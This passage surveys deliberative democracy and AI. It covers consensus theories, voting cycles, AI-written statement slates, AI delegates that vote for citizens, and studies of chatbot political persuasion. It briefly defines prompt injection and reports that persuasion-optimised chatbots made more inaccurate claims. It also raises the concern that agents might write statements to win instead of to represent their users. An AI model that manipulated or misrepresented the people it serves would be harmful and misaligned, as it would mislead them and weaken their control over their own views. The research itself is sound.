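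Habermas knows that real debates fall short of this standard, and he does not apply it to everything. He accepts that interest groups may have to bargain over who gets what, so the tour operator could settle for compensation. He also accepts that people will go on disagreeing about what makes a good life. But he thinks that fundamental political questions, such as what justice requires, have answers that people can reach by reasoning together.

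The American political philosopher John Rawls argues in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that free people will always hold different religious and moral views, even if they all think carefully. Evidence is often complicated, and people weigh the same considerations differently and have had different experiences. Rawls calls this lasting disagreement reasonable pluralism and considers it a normal result of people thinking freely, which directly challenges the agreement assumption.

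Rawls looks for agreement only on the basic principles of a just society. He hopes for an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different moral reasons. One person might support religious toleration because she believes everyone must answer to God for their own faith, and another because he values individuality. Rawls wants this consensus to be more than a truce, since a truce may collapse when one side becomes stronger.

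The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who supplied the example of toleration, doubts that even this agreement is firm. He points out that people who arrive at toleration by different routes will understand it differently, and will discover this just when they need the principle to settle a dispute. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999) he argues that politics exists because people need to act together although they disagree about what to do, including about justice. The government has to keep the road or close it, whether or not everyone agrees. On his account, a good discussion has not failed if it ends in a vote of seven to five. He defends majority voting as a respectful way to choose, because it counts each person's view equally and doesn't pretend that the losers have changed their minds.

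The political theorist Chantal Mouffe treats conflict as permanent. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000), she argues that every consensus depends on power and excludes somebody. She thinks no procedure is neutral, because people can follow it only if they already share many habits and judgments. She also argues that ending a debate rules out other possibilities, and that the people who end it should take responsibility for that instead of saying that reason required it.

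Mouffe wants democracy to turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. She allows for compromises but calls them "temporary respites in an ongoing confrontation". She warns that if parties stop offering a real choice, voters may become apathetic or turn to religious and ethnic movements that are much harder to compromise with. On this view, an AI mediator that produced smooth statements on every subject could make politics more dangerous by hiding the conflict.

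### The defenders' answer

Supporters of Habermas reply that full agreement is an ideal to aim for, and that the obstacles to it are practical. People rarely set aside all their own interests, but they can come closer to doing so. Mouffe answers that the differences they would have to set aside are what make communication possible. It is hard to think of an experiment that could settle this disagreement.

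The defenders' better reply is that Mouffe needs some consensus too. In her theory, adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but interpret it differently, which she calls a "conflictual consensus". She does not extend the same respect to positions that would subordinate other people. Dryzek and Niemeyer conclude that even the critics of consensus need a test for which positions belong in a democratic debate. Knops (2012), in *Integrating Agonism with Deliberation*, also tries to reconcile Mouffe's theory with deliberation.

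Dryzek and Niemeyer propose that people aim for meta-consensus, or agreement about what is in dispute. People reach it when they accept that their opponents' values are legitimate, that their opponents' beliefs are credible enough to discuss, or that a certain set of options is the one to choose from. On the Bloomfield Track, a Preservationist could accept that the community's needs matter and still vote to close the road.

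In their most impressive example, a mediator in Colorado brought together 60 to 70 people to advise the state on HIV and AIDS. The group included gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. The activists wanted to treat AIDS as a public health issue, while the Christians insisted it was a moral one. After months of meetings, they agreed that prevention methods should suit communities with a range of moral views. The Christians accepted sexually explicit material for gay audiences, and the activists accepted moral education in schools, though each side still objected to what the other had gained. Afterwards, a conversation about whether being gay was a lifestyle choice nearly turned into a fight, and the mediator suggested that everyone go home.

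This is much less than Habermas hoped for, but it produced policies that both sides could accept. It took months of work with a skilled mediator, and the policies were only advisory. It is also not always right to accept an opponent's values as legitimate. Dryzek and Niemeyer warn that doing so too early could have weakened the campaign against racial discrimination.

The later article *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) pairs meta-consensus with a second goal, called inter-subjective rationality. Roughly, people with similar values and beliefs should end up with similar policy preferences. This suggests a check on AI advisors. If two voters have the same priorities and believe the same things about the road, but their advisors recommend opposite votes, at least one advisor has probably made a mistake.

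### A cycle that perfect advisors cannot break

Even when people agree on the options, they may have no collective favourite. Suppose that 12 jurors must choose between closing the road, stabilising its steep slopes and sealing its surface, and that their AI advisors know their preferences perfectly:

| Jurors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Close | Stabilise | Seal |
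| Four | Stabilise | Seal | Close |
| Four | Seal | Close | Stabilise |

The last four want the road sealed or, failing that, closed, perhaps because they think a rough track damages the forest without giving residents reliable access. Eight jurors prefer closing the road to stabilising it, eight prefer stabilising it to sealing it, and eight prefer sealing it to closing it. Whichever option wins, two thirds of the jury would prefer one specific alternative to it.

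The 100 voters' preferences on campaign finance also formed a cycle, but the majorities differed slightly in size, so the Schulze method could still pick a winner. Here every majority is the same size, and no rule that treats all jurors and all options alike can pick one. If we rename "close" as "stabilise", "stabilise" as "seal" and "seal" as "close", the first row of the table becomes the second, the second becomes the third, and the third becomes the first. The full set of rankings is unchanged, so any argument for closing the road is an equally good argument for stabilising or sealing it. Such a rule can only declare a tie, and somebody has to break it by drawing lots, giving the chair an extra vote or leaving the road as it is.

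The advisors already have accurate records of these rankings. They could also report how strongly each juror feels, and adding up those strengths might break the tie. But somebody would have to decide how to compare one person's feelings with another's, and jurors would have the same reason to exaggerate as households with one of Beer's dials.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result in 1951. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking, whatever the individual rankings are. If such a rule puts A above B whenever everyone does, and its order for A and B depends only on how people rank those two, then it must make one person a dictator whose preferences always prevail.

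Deliberation can sometimes prevent a cycle by changing how people think about the options. If the jurors agree that the question is how much access to allow, the options form a line from closing through stabilising to sealing. Their preferences are single-peaked if each juror likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. The last four jurors would then rank stabilising second, and it would beat each of the other options by eight votes to four. This would remove the cycle, but eight of the 12 jurors would still not get their first choice.

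The real jury simplified the question differently, by treating it as a choice between closing the road and every other option. A choice between two options cannot produce a cycle. But whoever persuades people to see a question in a certain way gains influence over the answer. Before a deliberative poll on whether Australia should become a republic, people arranged the options by how elitist they seemed. Dryzek and Niemeyer think this may have been because campaigners attacked the proposal as a "politician's republic". After deliberating, people arranged the options from monarchy to republic instead.

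### Five statements instead of one

A group that wants to describe its opinions does not have to choose a single winner. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use a language model to write a short list of statements, called a slate, that represents different groups in proportion to their size. For 100 people and five statements, it works like this:

1. The language model reads what people have written and drafts several statements, each meant to appeal strongly to at least 20 of them.
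2. It predicts how each person would rate each draft. The software keeps the draft with the highest 20th-best rating, so that even the least enthusiastic of its 20 strongest supporters likes it as much as possible.
3. The software assigns those 20 people to the statement and sets them aside.
4. It repeats the process with the remaining 80 people, then 60, and so on until everyone has a statement.

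The goal is what the researchers call balanced justified representation. With *n* people and *k* statements, each statement must represent about *n*/*k* people. The slate fails if at least *n*/*k* people would all give the same other statement a certain rating or higher, but all rate their assigned statements below that level. Fish and colleagues proved that the process always meets this standard if the model's drafts and predictions are perfect, but in practice they are not.

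Suppose 60 of 100 people want to close the road and 40 want to keep it. A mediator looking for common ground might write that policy should respect both the rainforest and the people who live there. On a scale from 0 to 6, everyone gives this a 3. The statement is reasonable, but the government can't use it to decide whether to close the road. A slate could instead have three statements for closing the road, each with a different reason, and two for keeping it. Each person gives her own group's statement a 5 and the other side's statements a 0.

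Only a slate with three statements for closing the road and two for keeping it is proportional here. With four for closing and one for keeping, 20 of the road's supporters would be assigned to a statement they rate 0. All 20 would rate another statement for keeping the road 5, so the slate would fail. Five copies of the vague statement would also fail, because any 20 people on the same side could name a statement they like better.

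But if the organisers ask for only one statement, *n*/*k* is 100, and the vague statement fails only if all 100 people would rate some other statement higher. The same 100 people can therefore appear united or divided, depending on how many statements the organisers request. On Habermolt, Low and colleagues face a related trade-off between statements that people share and statements that anyone can use. The Habermas Machine gives minorities extra weight, but still within a single statement.

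Fish and colleagues wanted to avoid vague statements, and they explain why some older standards of proportionality would favour them. Suppose two people are choosing a slate of two statements. Each has a favourite that she rates 3 and the other rates 0, and both rate two bland statements 2. A standard that adds up each person's ratings for the whole slate would select the bland pair, which is worth 4 to each person instead of 3. Under balanced justified representation, each person instead gets her favourite.

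### The abortion trial

In August 2024 the researchers tested the method on abortion policy, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the language model. They recruited 100 Americans online, balanced by gender and 2020 vote. Participants wrote about their views and rated five example statements. From their answers, the process produced three statements in favour of broadly legal abortion, one against abortion in most cases, and one that accepted abortion in cases such as rape or danger to the mother's life and called for better education to prevent unwanted pregnancies.

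A new sample of 100 people then rated the slate. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so as to maximize the average rating. People rated their assigned statement 5.31 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, and 84 of them said it captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one person rated theirs below "well", the midpoint.

These are high scores for such a divisive subject, but simply asking GPT-4o to read everyone's answers and write five statements worked almost as well. Its slate had an average rating of 5.15, and 78 people gave their assigned statement one of the top two ratings. The difference between the slates could easily be due to chance. The more elaborate method did better on a test of proportionality, in which the researchers looked for the largest group whose members would all have been better represented by a statement from the other slate. That group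 had five people for the researchers' own slate and nine for the simpler one, both well short of the 20 needed to fail the test.

The slate's proportions also looked about right. For about 60 people in the first sample, the favourite example statement was one of the two most strongly in favour of legal abortion, and three of the five final statements took that side. But those three are very similar, so most of the slate repeats one position. A single statement with a note that it represents 60 people would be shorter and just as informative. About eight people preferred to allow abortion in the first trimester and restrict it afterwards, and none of the five statements clearly represents them. The rule doesn't entitle a group that small to its own statement.

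In a follow-up to *Generative Social Choice* with the same main title, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) make the method more flexible by limiting the total number of words instead of fixing the number of statements. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, the majority's view gets nine tenths of the words. They also prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. Their system did better than four alternatives on data from drug reviews and a Polis discussion.

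For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on each other's statements alongside the AI's slate. The organisers would reject the slate if the votes on any participant's statement showed that the slate had failed to represent a large enough group. This would catch some of the model's errors and give people the final say on how the slate describes them.

### Decisions, losers and second chances

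A slate divided three to two gives the government a good idea of what people think about the road, but it doesn't determine whether the road should close. A designer who puts AI-run deliberation into an imagined society still has to give that society a decision rule. The real jury ended with seven of its 12 members in favour of closing the road. That would have been enough under majority rule, but a two-thirds rule would have required eight. A two-thirds rule protects minorities from sudden changes, but it also favours the existing policy. Here it would have left the road open against the wishes of most jurors.

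The losers also need rights that the majority cannot vote away. If the road closes, residents might have a right to compensation or to another way of reaching a hospital. They should also remain free to criticise the decision and campaign against it. A court could enforce such rights, but Waldron objects that people disagree about rights as well, and that judges settle their own disagreements by majority vote. If a society gives the final word to a court or an AI system, people will still disagree, but a smaller group or a machine will decide the outcome.

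Finally, people need a way to reopen the question. The original decision could set a date for a review, and a petition with enough signatures could bring it forward. If reopening is too easy, whoever has the most free time can keep fighting until everyone else gives up, but if it is too hard, a temporary majority can make its choice permanent. Some decisions are also physically harder to reverse than others. The government could reopen a closed road fairly quickly, but cleared rainforest might take centuries to recover.

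## AI delegates that speak or vote for a citizen, 2018 to 2026

Most citizens have little time to take part in public decisions. César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, sees this as the main obstacle to direct democracy. In a 2018 talk, transcribed in Amara's *A bold idea to replace politicians*, he proposed giving each citizen a software agent that could read every bill and vote on it.

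### A senate of digital twins

Hidalgo pointed out that the 114th United States Congress (2015 to 2017) considered more than 9,000 bills and passed more than 300 laws. No voter could follow that many. He thought liquid democracy would not help much, because a few people would end up deciding for all their followers. He suggested automating politicians instead, to create "a senate that has as many senators as we have citizens".

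A user would first give her agent data, such as her reading habits, social media posts or psychological test results. She would then choose an algorithm from an open marketplace to predict her vote on each bill from this data. She could inspect the algorithm's record, leave it on autopilot or have it ask her before every decision. The algorithm is a digital twin because it predicts her votes, and it becomes a delegate when she leaves it on autopilot.

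Despite the talk's title, Hidalgo says in *Augmented Democracy* that he does not want to replace existing democracies, and he calls for unofficial, non-binding trials. To stop one company from holding everybody's data, he would have people store their own with a provider they choose, as they do with email, though he concedes this would make the system harder to update. He also thought the technology was not ready. The voice assistant and social robot in his own home did not work reliably.

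His evidence that people lack attention comes from online voting. Madrid let residents decide how to spend about €30 million, but only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes. A Chilean website that invites the public to vote on Senate bills had run for more than a decade but drew only a few thousand votes per bill. But some people may not have voted because they had no opinion, in which case a delegate would have no view to represent.

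### The Brazilian test

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested whether language models could predict a citizen's political choices. The data came from a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. It asked visitors to choose between pairs of proposals from the programmes of the main candidates, Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices among 67 proposals. Each volunteer made about 33 choices on average, out of 2,211 possible pairs, so a delegate would have to guess nearly all of a person's preferences.

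The researchers fine-tuned six models on the choices of half the participants, along with each person's age, sex, education, location and political leaning. The models then predicted the other half's choices. LLaMA-2 was the most accurate at 76.7%, followed by GPT-3.5 Turbo at 70.4%. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

A simpler method is to assume that people always favour their own candidate's programme. The six models were more accurate than this rule in 21 of 24 cases. When left-wing participants chose one of Lula's proposals, for example, every model was right at least 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the rule. The models also predicted choices between two proposals from the same candidate, to which the rule doesn't apply, with 65% to 77% accuracy. This supports Hidalgo's complaint that politicians offer packages that don't fit anyone exactly.

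However, the main test did not really test personal delegates, because the models had no data on the earlier choices of the people they were predicting. Two women of the same age, city, education and politics would have received identical predictions. When the team added some of a person's own choices, the models' estimates of the whole group's preferences improved.

The predictions were also less accurate for conservatives and centrists than for people on the left, and less accurate for people without a university education. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some predictions, in the worst cases more than 30% of the time.

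All six models are now several generations old. Newer ones would probably be less sensitive to the order of the options, but no model can predict from a woman's age and city alone whether she cares more about subsidised pharmacies or clean energy.

Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), reports the same Brazilian results and then turns to political parties. For each of several Swiss parties, he built agents from the parliamentary records of individual lawmakers and had them write joint statements on 12 proposals that later went to a popular vote. The statements often covered more of a party's internal views than its official communications did, mainly for parties of the left and centre. This doesn't mean the agents would represent a party better in a campaign, because it may leave out internal disagreements on purpose. The thesis also covers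 prompt injection, in which an attacker's text contains instructions meant to change what the model does.

### What the errors add up to

If LLaMA-2 had voted for a citizen on 300 laws with the accuracy it achieved in Brazil, it would have voted against her wishes about 70 times. But the overall results might still have been right, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out.

Suppose that 55% of a large electorate supports a bill and that each delegate votes as its citizen would 77% of the time. The share of votes in favour would be 0.55 × 0.77 + 0.45 × 0.23, or 52.7%. The bill would still pass, with a smaller majority than it should have, even though delegates would have cast nearly a quarter of citizens' votes the wrong way.

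If 55% of citizens support a bill, and delegates vote correctly for 70% of its supporters and 80% of its opponents, the share in favour is 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.20, or 47.5%, and the bill fails. A conservative majority could lose this way if models continue to predict left-wing voters more accurately.

The Brazilian data suggest that the models are more useful for estimating a group's opinion than for representing one person. The choices of a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were with the whole group. Adding predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75%. The predictions helped much less when the initial sample was a quarter of the participants. A pollster could use this method without claiming to know how any particular person would vote.

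### What makes a delegate faithful?

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, offer a formal definition of good representation. One possible standard is that a delegate should say exactly what the person would have said. They think this asks too much, because her spelling and style rarely affect the decision. Comparing individual replies can also miss something, since small differences may grow as the discussion continues. Their own standard is that delegates should lead to the same group outcomes as the people they represent, judged by how much the participants value those outcomes. They measure how far a set of delegates falls short:

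Gap = max *L*(E[*Q*(ω)], E[*Q*(ω′)])

Here ω is the outcome when people take part themselves, and ω′ is the outcome with delegates. *Q* gives the value of an outcome to each participant, E averages over chance, and *L* measures the difference between the two averages. The gap is the maximum of this difference over the decision procedures and ways of valuing outcomes that the researchers choose to consider, and it is zero for a perfect delegate.

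The worst case matters because a bad delegate can easily go unnoticed. If Maria wants a tram line and the town supports it by 60 votes to 40, a delegate that wrongly votes against it only changes the count to 59 to 41. The tram line still goes ahead, so the gap for this vote is zero. A procedure that gave Maria the deciding vote would expose the mistake.

The researchers tested the idea with records from the Habermas Machine experiments, in which people criticised a draft statement before the software revised it. They trained models on 1,332 sessions and tested them on 330 others with different people and questions. The models were given the question, each person's opinion and the draft, and generated a critique on that person's behalf. One participant, for example, accepted a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model's critique included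 the same point, while the smaller one's only praised the draft.

When the trained models' critiques replaced those of one member or the whole group, another model estimated that the revised statements were worth about as much to the people represented as statements based on their own critiques. Nobody asked the participants. Replacing one person's critique made fairly little difference even when the model was poor, probably because the mediator tended to ignore unusual critiques, much as Maria's delegate went unnoticed in a 60 to 40 vote.

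Another advantage for the models was that each person had just written her own opinion on the question. Jarrett and colleagues intend their delegates for simulations that help designers improve a decision procedure before people use it, and do not recommend them as substitutes for people who are accountable for real decisions.

### How Habermolt represents its users

A delegate on Habermolt may have to speak on a question its user has never seen. It relies on its memory of its interviews with her. Low and colleagues designed this memory as an ordinary text document, which the delegate uses in every discussion. When it looks for new discussions, it joins only those where it judges that it knows her views well enough. She can also send it to a particular discussion, and it then interviews her about the topic before writing her opinion.

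The agents also write the statements that compete to represent the group. An agent can add a statement if it finds that an important position is missing. Every agent ranks all the statements, and the software chooses a winner by the Schulze method. When somebody adds a new statement, the software puts it in the middle of each existing ranking until the agents reconsider. For example, if an agent had ranked four statements, the new one would go in third place.

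Discussions have no fixed end, and the software recounts as soon as a user corrects her agent's work. Her weekly email shows the action by her agent that another language model rates as most likely to have misrepresented her.

When the researchers wrote their 2026 report, 159 agents had submitted 2,404 opinions across the site's 140 discussions, an average of about 15 per agent and 17 per discussion.

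### Did the opinions belong to the users?

The researchers measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were. As in the Habermas Machine experiments, a program turned each text into a list of numbers. They then calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of lists, **a** and **b**:

Similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the denominator adjusts for the lists' overall size. Two texts with the same meaning should score close to 1. Opinions that agents wrote on their own scored 0.745 on average, while those written after an interview on the topic scored 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written without an interview began with the words "Technical safety governance is". A longer memory did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive, and if anything they were slightly more like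 everyone else's.

Low and colleagues suspect that the agents were partly expressing the language model's usual view instead of the user's. The interviews seem to have helped, but the comparison includes only 33 opinions written after an interview, against 766 written without one. People willing to be interviewed may also already have more distinctive opinions. And if users do agree with each other, similar opinions are accurate. A more direct test would be to have users rate both kinds of opinion without knowing which was which.

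### Statements that people share and statements they can use

The researchers also compared ten ways of writing a group's final statement, using the opinions from ten discussions. Two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, judged whether each statement represented each agent's user better than a plain summary did. They also rated how ready each statement was to become policy, from 1 for a general principle to 5 for a drafted policy.

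| How the statement was written | Preferred to the plain summary | Readiness as policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank statements, as on the site | 62% (OpenAI), 93% (Anthropic) | 2.2 (OpenAI), 1.5 (Anthropic) |
| One model writes it, with instructions to be specific | 26% (OpenAI), 87% (Anthropic) | 3.9 (OpenAI), 2.9 (Anthropic) |

Low and colleagues conclude that no method is best at both representing people and producing a statement ready to become policy. A statement that represents everyone tends to be vague, and specifying who must do what by when gives somebody a reason to object. But the size of the trade-off depends heavily on which model judges the statements. The OpenAI model rated the specific statement much less representative, while the Anthropic model rated it nearly as representative and about twice as ready to become policy. With only ten discussions and no human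 ratings, it is hard to know which model's ratings to trust.

The researchers had worried that agents would write statements to win instead of to represent their users. Methods that kept writing and ranking separate did worse, so this does not seem to have done much harm. The researchers suggest having a model rewrite the winning statement to make it more specific. The new version might lose some support, so people would need a chance to reject it.

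### Why so few people corrected their agents

Only 8 of the 91 users with agents hosted on the site had ever revised an opinion, and doing so can be a lot of work. A correction can update the agent's memory, but this affects only what the agent does later. If the memory was wrong from the start, a user with an average agent may have to check and correct about 15 opinions one by one, and more if her agent is more active. The software also cannot distinguish a corrected mistake from a change of mind.

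In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, a July 2026 essay about the project, Low and Duys write that they added revision as an afterthought and came to see it as the most important part. They think people do not bother to check an agent when nothing depends on the result. If so, users might check more often when money or a law was at stake, but a mistake they missed would also do more damage.

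Habermolt is a useful trial of a design but too small to show how delegates would work in a town or a country. Its users chose to join, so they are probably more comfortable with AI than most people. None of its discussions had to produce a decision that would affect anyone, and nobody had much reason to cheat. Low and Duys acknowledge that somebody could enter several agents or give an agent exaggerated opinions to influence the result.

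### When delegates share a model

Condorcet's result depends on independent mistakes, but delegates that run on the same language model will often misread a bill in the same way. The effect depends on the correlation between their errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the delegates always make the same ones. A group of *n* delegates is then roughly as informative as a smaller number of independent voters:

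Effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the votes of 101 AI delegates have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, they are equivalent to about 9 independent votes. If each delegate is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 73% of the time, compared with 98% for 101 independent voters of the same accuracy. Adding more delegates barely helps, because even a million are equivalent to about 10 independent voters.

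The same problem arises when delegates predict preferences and there is no right answer. Suppose 55% of citizens support a bill, but a shared model wrongly classifies it as cutting pensions, so a tenth of the supporters' delegates vote against it. The bill then gets 49.5% of the vote and fails, no matter how many citizens there are.

Hidalgo's marketplace is meant to give people a choice of algorithms, and Gudiño and colleagues argue that competition among suppliers reduces the risk of manipulation. Competition would also make errors less alike if different models made different mistakes, but the early evidence on this is discouraging. In the Brazilian study, a majority vote of the six models worked no better than one model. On Habermolt, some users ran agents on their own software, and those agents' opinions were as similar as the other agents' opinions, with a similarity of 0.747.

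Neither result is conclusive. The Brazilian models all lacked the same information about the voters, which could explain why they made the same mistakes. Low and colleagues presume that the outside agents used a wider range of models but do not report which ones.

### The case for delegates

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from a book by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, argues that elections give governments very little information. A voter chooses a candidate every few years and answers yes or no to a few ballot questions. A popular measure may fail because its wording is slightly wrong, and its supporters may have to wait years for another chance. An AI delegate could choose from many versions of a measure. On California's Proposition 4, it could say that its user wants public money in campaigns but only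 with a strict spending cap.

Schneier and Sanders also hope delegates would help people who rarely get their way. Poorer citizens vote less often, and members of a minority may lose every election in their district. If everyone had an equally good delegate, these people would have more influence. They add that most citizens already leave important decisions to institutions they know little about.

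*Democracy on Mars 3* imagines delegates that write policy as well as vote on it. Whoever decides what goes on a ballot has a lot of power over the result. Delegates that negotiated over every possible policy would take that power away, but much of it might pass to the people who design the negotiations.

To reduce errors, Schneier and Sanders suggest that a delegate guess its user's view of a new question and then check with her. Both would learn how often it needs to ask. Suppose it is confident about 200 of the 300 laws and correct on 95% of those. It would make about 10 mistakes instead of 70, and she would answer questions about the other 100 laws over two years, or roughly one a week. That is much less work than reading every bill, though more than most people do now.

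Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes that personal agents vote on all legislation. She compares an agent to a lawyer who brings expertise to a client's case, whereas Hidalgo's twin mainly predicts what its user would choose. If a citizen supports a rent freeze but her agent expects it to make housing scarcer, a twin would vote for the freeze, while an agent acting as a lawyer might vote against it. A designer has to decide which kind of agent the citizen has asked for.

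Lavi worries that citizens who bear no responsibility for a law may vote carelessly, so she would keep a constitution and use separate procedures for more fundamental laws. To objections about privacy, she replies that armies and banks already protect their digital secrets, and that people now care less about keeping their politics private. The second point is weak, because someone who posts her opinions online may still want to hide a particular vote from her employer.

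She finds it hardest to explain how such a system would begin, since the leaders who set it up would have to give away their power. Her answer is a version of Pascal's wager, in which the idea has a small chance of happening if somebody develops it and no chance otherwise. But the wager leaves out the possibility that a government builds the system and keeps control of it.

Voters have shown little enthusiasm for AI politicians so far. Gudiño and colleagues report that a candidate known as AI Mayor won 4,013 votes in Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, in 2018 and only 516 in 2022. AI Mayor was a single AI meant to represent everyone, so these results are weak evidence of what people would think of an AI that represented only them.

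### Prediction is not a mandate

A husband who always knows how his wife will vote still has no right to fill in her ballot. Low and Duys accept this objection to AI delegates, writing that knowing what someone would prefer is "a long way from holding a mandate". Predicting a citizen's vote more accurately does not give a delegate more right to cast it. That right has to come from the citizen's permission, which she should understand and be able to withdraw.

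Users give Hidalgo's autopilot permission by choosing to switch it on. They would be agreeing in advance to votes on questions they have not seen, as people do when they elect a legislator. But opponents and journalists look for a legislator's mistakes, which gives some protection even to voters who pay little attention. Usually only the user has much reason to check a private delegate, and on Habermolt users rarely did. Hidalgo has raised the idea of an expiry date for people's stated preferences, and a similar limit on the delegate's permission would at least make users look at its record from time to time.

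A delegate can also influence the views it then represents. Low and Duys give the example of a parent in a discussion about banning social media for children under 15. She leans towards a ban if the delegate asks how worried she is about children's mental health, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The delegate can accurately report whichever answer she gives.

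### Can a citizen deliberate by proxy?

At America in One Room, Republican support for admitting fewer refugees roughly halved over a weekend of discussion. AI delegates trained on the participants' opinions from the week before would have reported the original level of support. They would have passed the usual accuracy tests while representing opinions that many of these Republicans no longer held.

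Even if a delegate correctly predicted how its user would change her mind, she would not have heard the arguments or met the people who made them. *Democracy on Mars 3* makes the related point that a system that only combines preferences leaves out the mutual respect and common identity that democracy can create. Schneier and Sanders worry that people would lose the habit of debate and start to believe the AI's version of their opinions. They can accept people forgetting how to drive if AI drives the cars, but not people forgetting how to govern themselves.

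Hidalgo answers that delegates could start a debate instead of replacing it. A university or newspaper could publish how a "congress of avatars" would vote on gun laws or a wealth tax, and people could then argue about the result. This use also avoids most of the problem of mandates, because the delegates' votes would be forecasts that nobody would have to obey.

Low and Duys agree that much of the value of deliberation is in taking part. They want delegates for decisions where the people affected would otherwise have no say, such as a rent increase that a tenants' committee approves while most tenants are at work. An imperfect delegate may well be better than none in such cases. But if delegates become cheap and familiar, organisers who might have paid for a citizens' assembly will have a reason to use delegates instead.

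## Whether a personal AI can protect its user from manipulation

A citizen who votes for herself, instead of leaving it to a delegate, still has to deal with campaigns, companies and foreign governments that want to change her mind, and they can use AI too. Hopeful designs rely here on the protection assumption, that her own AI will notice manipulation and neutralise it. For this to work, a chain of conditions has to hold:

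- The advisor sees the message.
- It recognises manipulation.
- It can tell manipulation from honest persuasion.
- The user believes its warning and acts on it.
- Nobody has compromised the advisor, and it does not mislead her itself.

The chain can fail if just one of its five links fails. If each link held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time.

### How well chatbots persuade

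A chatbot can change political opinions noticeably in about ten minutes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, the conversation raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would raise it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

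The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence, which worked better than telling stories or appealing to people's moral values. Training also increased persuasiveness. The team built a reward model much like the one in the Habermas Machine, but theirs predicted which of a dozen or more possible replies would change the person's mind most. This made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a much larger one from OpenAI, so a manipulator doesn't need the resources of a big technology company.

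Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point to its persuasive effect, much less than many people feared. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones, and they saw no clear benefit from conversation. In the much larger British experiments, however, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message from the same model.

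Opinions of candidates are harder to change. Before the 2024 American election, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 people to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale after three rounds of messages. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes. Political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, though that is not quite the same measure.

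The effect was much larger, ten points or more, in a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Voters probably have weaker opinions on such measures than on presidential candidates. If so, a voter with ten minutes to spend on Proposition 4 is easier to sway on that measure than on the presidential race.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 top competitive debaters, each a semifinalist or better at a leading international tournament. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, AI raised the average gift by 21p, while professional canvassers raised it by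 7p.

The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers held it to the debaters' speed and message length. Normally it sent about 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. This suggests a possible defence, where an advisor shortens a long message to a few main points before the user reads it. But the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a debater who had practised against it, so this defence would still leave the user open to a lot of influence.

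### Accuracy, and how long the effect lasts

Making a chatbot more persuasive tends to make it less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, 62% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to emphasise information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive set-ups made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and got 30% of them wrong, while the average was about 6 claims, with 16% wrong. In Lin and colleagues' experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported their opponents, although all were told to stick to facts.

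Hackenburg and colleagues found, however, that the number of claims a chatbot made predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true. When they told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. This suggests that false claims are not what makes a chatbot persuasive, so an advisor that removed them would leave most of the persuasion intact and would not correct a one-sided selection of true facts.

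People still need help spotting false claims. In the 2026 experiments, people were hardly more likely to feel that a persuader had lied when more of the persuader's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). AI is much better at this. In the 2025 study, a language model with web search rated the accuracy of claims much as professional fact-checkers did (a correlation of 0.84). So an advisor could probably recognise plain falsehoods quite well, at least on subjects with reliable information online.

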